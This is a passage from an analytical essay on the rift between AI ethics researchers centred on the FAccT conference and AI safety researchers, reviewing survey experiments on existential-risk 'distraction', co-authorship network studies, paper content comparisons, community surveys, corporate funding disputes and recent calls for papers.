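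Häggström sees whether the existential risk is real as a crucial question. If it isn't, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, but if it is, silencing people who work on it would be a serious mistake. He argues that it is real, because machines far more capable than humans are possible and perhaps near, and nobody has a convincing plan for giving them safe goals. He also says that ethicists rarely offer good counterarguments, and speculates about psychological reasons for their dismissal. This speculation could undermine his attempt to make peace, since ethicists already resent having their objections explained away as concern for status.

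The charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms also depends on a causal claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of the claim into two steps, in which the talk increases hype and investment, and these then draw attention away from present harms. Either step could be wrong. For example, ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may have caused the worry. Häggström adds that attention need not be fixed, since alarm about one danger of AI can make people more interested in the others.

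The best experimental evidence counts against the charge of distraction, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, the existential items raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18. In the second, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which did look like distraction but fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not recur in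 the third and largest experiment, where the difference was a statistically insignificant 0.11 points in the other direction. An earlier experiment by Friedrich, with only 82 people, had found that first thinking about AI safety increased support for tackling problems in AI ethics. But ethicists complain mostly about regulators, academics and funders, and, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't settle whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted. Grunewald's 2023 analysis, which Häggström also cites, addresses that complaint more directly. Attention and resources for AI ethics seem to have risen substantially during the rest of 2023, after the surge of coverage of existential risk that spring. They might have risen more without that coverage, because interest in AI of every kind was growing.

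## What publication data and surveys show about the label

"FAccT" can serve as a name for one side of the dispute only if AI ethics and AI safety researchers form two separate communities and conference participants hold roughly the same views. Researchers have tested the first condition with publication data. The evidence on the second comes from surveys and from reviews of the conference's papers, and it is older and more limited.

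### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured what they call a "schism" by examining who had written papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and NeurIPS. They kept those with at least one of 114 safety terms (such as "power-seeking") or 102 ethics terms (such as "algorithmic bias"), then used a language model to discard any that were not mainly about either subject. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, they classed 2,874 with only safety terms as safety, 2,959 with only ethics terms as ethics, and 609 with both as mixed. They labelled each author based on all of that person's papers together.

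The 814 FAccT papers, about one in eight of the total, were therefore classed by their terms rather than by where they appeared. The label may still have had some influence, because the ethics terms came partly from surveys of "FATE" research. Some of the terms are also oddly sorted. "Transparency" is an ethics term but "explainability" is a safety term, although people have discussed how to explain a model's output since the first FATML workshop. "Testing" and "validation" are also safety terms, so "safety" here covers far more than loss of human control.

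Roytburg and Miller then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of the links join two people on the same side, a measure known as homophily.

That homophily figure means little unless it is compared with what chance alone would produce. If half the authors were on each side and co-authorship links formed at random, 25% of links (0.5 × 0.5) would join two safety authors and another 25% would join two ethics authors, so homophily would be 50%. If 70% of the authors were on one side, it would be 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

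The homophily expected by chance in Roytburg and Miller's network can be calculated from their other figures. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% join two safety authors, and of those that involve an ethics author, 68.2% join two ethics authors. These percentages are consistent with the overall homophily of 83.1% only if there are just two groups, with safety authors making up about 55% of the ends of links and ethics authors about 45%. Chance would then give a homophily of about 51%, far below 83.1%.

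It is less clear how Roytburg and Miller classified the mixed authors, who were 51% of those with two or more papers. Presumably they put each one on the nearer side. They can't have left mixed authors out, because homophily among the remaining pure authors would then be 100%. A joint paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms, which is impossible.

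The same problem makes the measure partly circular, because each joint paper adds the same terms to both authors' records and so makes their labels more alike. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling removes this effect only from the comparison, not from the real figure. Their second network, which links papers that share an author, is less affected because each paper's label comes from its own text. Homophily in that network was 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance. This is still a real divide, but a much smaller one. Some of it must also be ordinary specialisation, since a person who has written one paper on fairness is likely to write another. A comparison with two neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well would show how much, but Roytburg and Miller didn't make one.

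Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the underlying result is about authors rather than papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these passed through the 5% of authors with the most connections. With randomly shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Well-connected people are on most of the chains in this network however one divides it, so the finding is very weak evidence that the link between ethics and safety is fragile.

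A chain of at most five steps connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. It connects 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. An ethics author is thus slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a close-knit ethics camp.

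Co-authorship data don't show what researchers believe. Researchers can write a paper on benchmarks together while disagreeing completely about existential risk, or share the same views without ever meeting. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship also misses other kinds of intellectual exchange, such as reading each other's work.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of 3,550 papers, about half classed as AI ethics and half as AI safety. The ethics half is the complete proceedings of FAccT (937 papers) and of AIES (833), a similar conference on AI, ethics and society. They did not filter this half by topic, so a FAccT paper on AI safety would have counted as ethics. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from laboratories and individual researchers, because AI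 safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh removed papers from this half that weren't about safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assumed that FAccT and AI ethics are the same thing when they chose the papers. Their data can therefore show how papers at these two conferences differ from AI safety research, but not that this assumption is correct.

One annotator read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy. The annotator did this once with a separate list of categories for each field and once with a combined list, which allowed a FAccT paper to get a safety category. Only the ethics papers dealt much with the management of workers by algorithms, data collection without consent, or people's inability to challenge automated decisions, and only the safety papers dealt much with AI systems that improve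 themselves or collude with each other. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their research, but safety researchers almost never did.

The two fields also overlapped a lot. Both studied opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse, though often for different reasons. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want explanations of AI systems so that someone can be held accountable for failures, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent failures. The two sets of papers have also become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. This may be a real convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools could be making everyone's abstracts sound alike.

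They describe four ways of dealing with the dispute: attacking the other side, ignoring it, sharing a venue with it without engaging with its arguments, and "critical bridging". They favour critical bridging, in which researchers state their disagreements openly and work together on problems both fields already study. They don't try to reconcile the two sides' values, and they admit that confrontation may sometimes be better, for example when a compromise would let companies use ethics or safety for show. The overlap in topics makes their proposal feasible. It is unclear whether joint work would also reduce the hostility, because they studied papers and not people.

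### What people at FAccT think

For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues surveyed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers from the 2018 to 2021 conferences by email, and 60 replied (about 6.5%). People with strong feelings about the conference were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may differ considerably from those for the community as a whole.

The best evidence for a shared outlook is the respondents' politics. Of the 54 people who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and nobody chose conservative or libertarian. The others wrote in their own answers, most often "socialist". These answers don't show what respondents thought about existential risk, because both the left and the right are divided on it. None of the survey's four main open questions was about existential risk. When Laufer and colleagues asked which other values the conference should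 address, the answers included "safety", but it is unclear what kind the respondents meant.

The respondents disagreed about the purpose of the research. Laufer and colleagues describe a "striking divide" between technical, social-scientific and activist camps. One person said that some participants value incremental progress while others think only revolutionary progress means anything. Another had heard people talk about engineers with "true disdain", and a third asked whether the community did things or just complained. Others, by contrast, complained that researchers make small improvements to a technology without asking whether anyone should use it. Respondents also criticised the conference as an echo chamber that focused too much on machine learning and took American values for granted.

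Laufer and colleagues also classified the papers from those four years by topic and field. About 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with accountability and 26% with transparency (a paper could count under several topics). They classed 61% as science and engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or arts. People who know the conference only from disputes about AI might expect more social criticism and less mathematics.

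Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, thought there was too little social criticism. They reviewed 526 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2021 and recorded whether each one discussed unequal effects on different groups. A quarter of the FAccT papers and half of the AIES papers did not mention any impact on people. The ethics side is stereotyped as worrying mainly about such harms, so a quarter is a lot. However, the share of papers that mentioned no impact, across both conferences, fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021.

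Birhane and colleagues used COMPAS as their case study. American courts use this software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and many researchers had used its data to test ways to make these predictions fairer. Birhane and colleagues objected that few of these researchers asked why the police arrest some people more than others, or whether better predictions would help the people concerned.

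These ratings depend on a moral position. Birhane and colleagues believe that AI ethics should start from the experience of marginalised people, and they rated some papers "inadequate" for failing to do so. One such paper presented a mathematical model of affirmative action and said that the model did not try to correct past injustice. The annotators agreed very closely, which shows that they applied the scheme consistently but not that the scheme is right. Researchers whose papers were rated low would presumably reject the scheme, and they were publishing at the same conferences. Birhane and colleagues describe the field's values and goals as "at times contradictory".

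They do fit the stereotype in one way, because they give "threats from super-intelligence" as an example of the hypothetical questions that could distract AI ethics from harm to actual people. So at least some FAccT authors hold the view that people attribute to the whole group, but neither study shows how many.

Both are also dated, because the papers and conferences they cover predate ChatGPT and the pause letter. The online poll that Dudy and colleagues ran in 2025 is newer but no more representative. The number of voters equaled about 6.5% of the membership of the conference's main Slack channel, coincidentally the same percentage as in the earlier survey. Across all statements, 49.1% of the votes were to agree, 16.6% to disagree and 34.3% to pass. These totals are weak evidence of consensus, because they depend heavily on which statements people happened to write and about a third of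 the votes expressed no opinion.

### The dispute over corporate influence

Some of the harshest criticism of FAccT from within has been about money. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued that technology companies take part to look ethical. These companies sponsor the conference and pay the salaries of many of its organisers.

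Their main example was a 2021 FAccT paper about Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Pymetrics funded a team at Northeastern University to audit the software using only criteria that the company supplied. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The arrangement helped the auditors by giving them access to the company's normally secret source code. But a company that chooses the criteria can keep an audit away from its worst problems, even if the auditors do everything else correctly.

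Young and colleagues compared this with medicine, where reviews of many drug trials have found that company-funded trials more often produce results that favour the company. One audit can't establish such a pattern at FAccT, but it shows how one could arise and why disclosing the funding, as the auditors did, may not be enough.

Young and colleagues wanted stricter rules on conflicts of interest, more room for activists, and "agonistic dissensus", which roughly means open political conflict in place of polite consensus. FAccT published their paper in its own proceedings. Some of Laufer and colleagues' respondents wanted to limit corporate researchers' role in organising the conference, while others hoped it could find a way for them to contribute. Some of FAccT's own members consider it too close to big technology companies, even though some people use its name as a label for those companies'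 critics.

### AI safety at recent conferences

FAccT's organisers now explicitly invite some work on AI safety. In a blog post (FAccT, 2024), the chairs of the 2025 conference announced a longer list of topics, hoping to make the conference more of a "big tent". The 2025 call for papers included "technical approaches to AI safety", value alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values) and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

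In its 2026 call, ACM FAccT kept value alignment and red teaming but replaced "technical approaches" to AI safety with "sociotechnical approaches". The reason is unclear. The new wording could exclude a purely mathematical paper on controlling AI, but both calls already ruled out work without "deep engagement" with the social side of computing. The change may also not be meant to keep safety researchers out. At the Stanford workshop for safety and FATE researchers, the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that the best hope of setting goals such as safety was to combine deep technical work with an understanding of incentives and power (Stanford HAI, 2024).

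Both calls also exclude work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", much as the 2019 strategic plan did. This excludes research on loss of control only to the extent that reviewers consider the risk purely hypothetical. A reviewer who thinks the risk is negligible could reject a paper that a safety researcher would consider urgent.

It is harder to establish how much safety work the conference has accepted. The Oxford Internet Institute listed a paper on topics for talks between the United States and China about AI risks among its contributions to the 2025 programme. The Stanford AI Lab (2025) listed one on why language models cannot safely replace mental health providers, which is about the safety of chatbots people already use, not loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most work on malicious use in the ethics papers, including jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring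 its restrictions), dated from 2024 or later.

FAccT (2026) reported a record 985 submissions for the 2026 conference in Montreal, of which the chairs accepted 325. Evaluation was the most common main area, with 115 papers, followed by people's experiences with computer systems (78) and power and practice (40). AI safety was not a separate area. The organisers mentioned it under both evaluation and system development, alongside fairness and privacy, so these figures don't show how many of the 325 papers were about safety.
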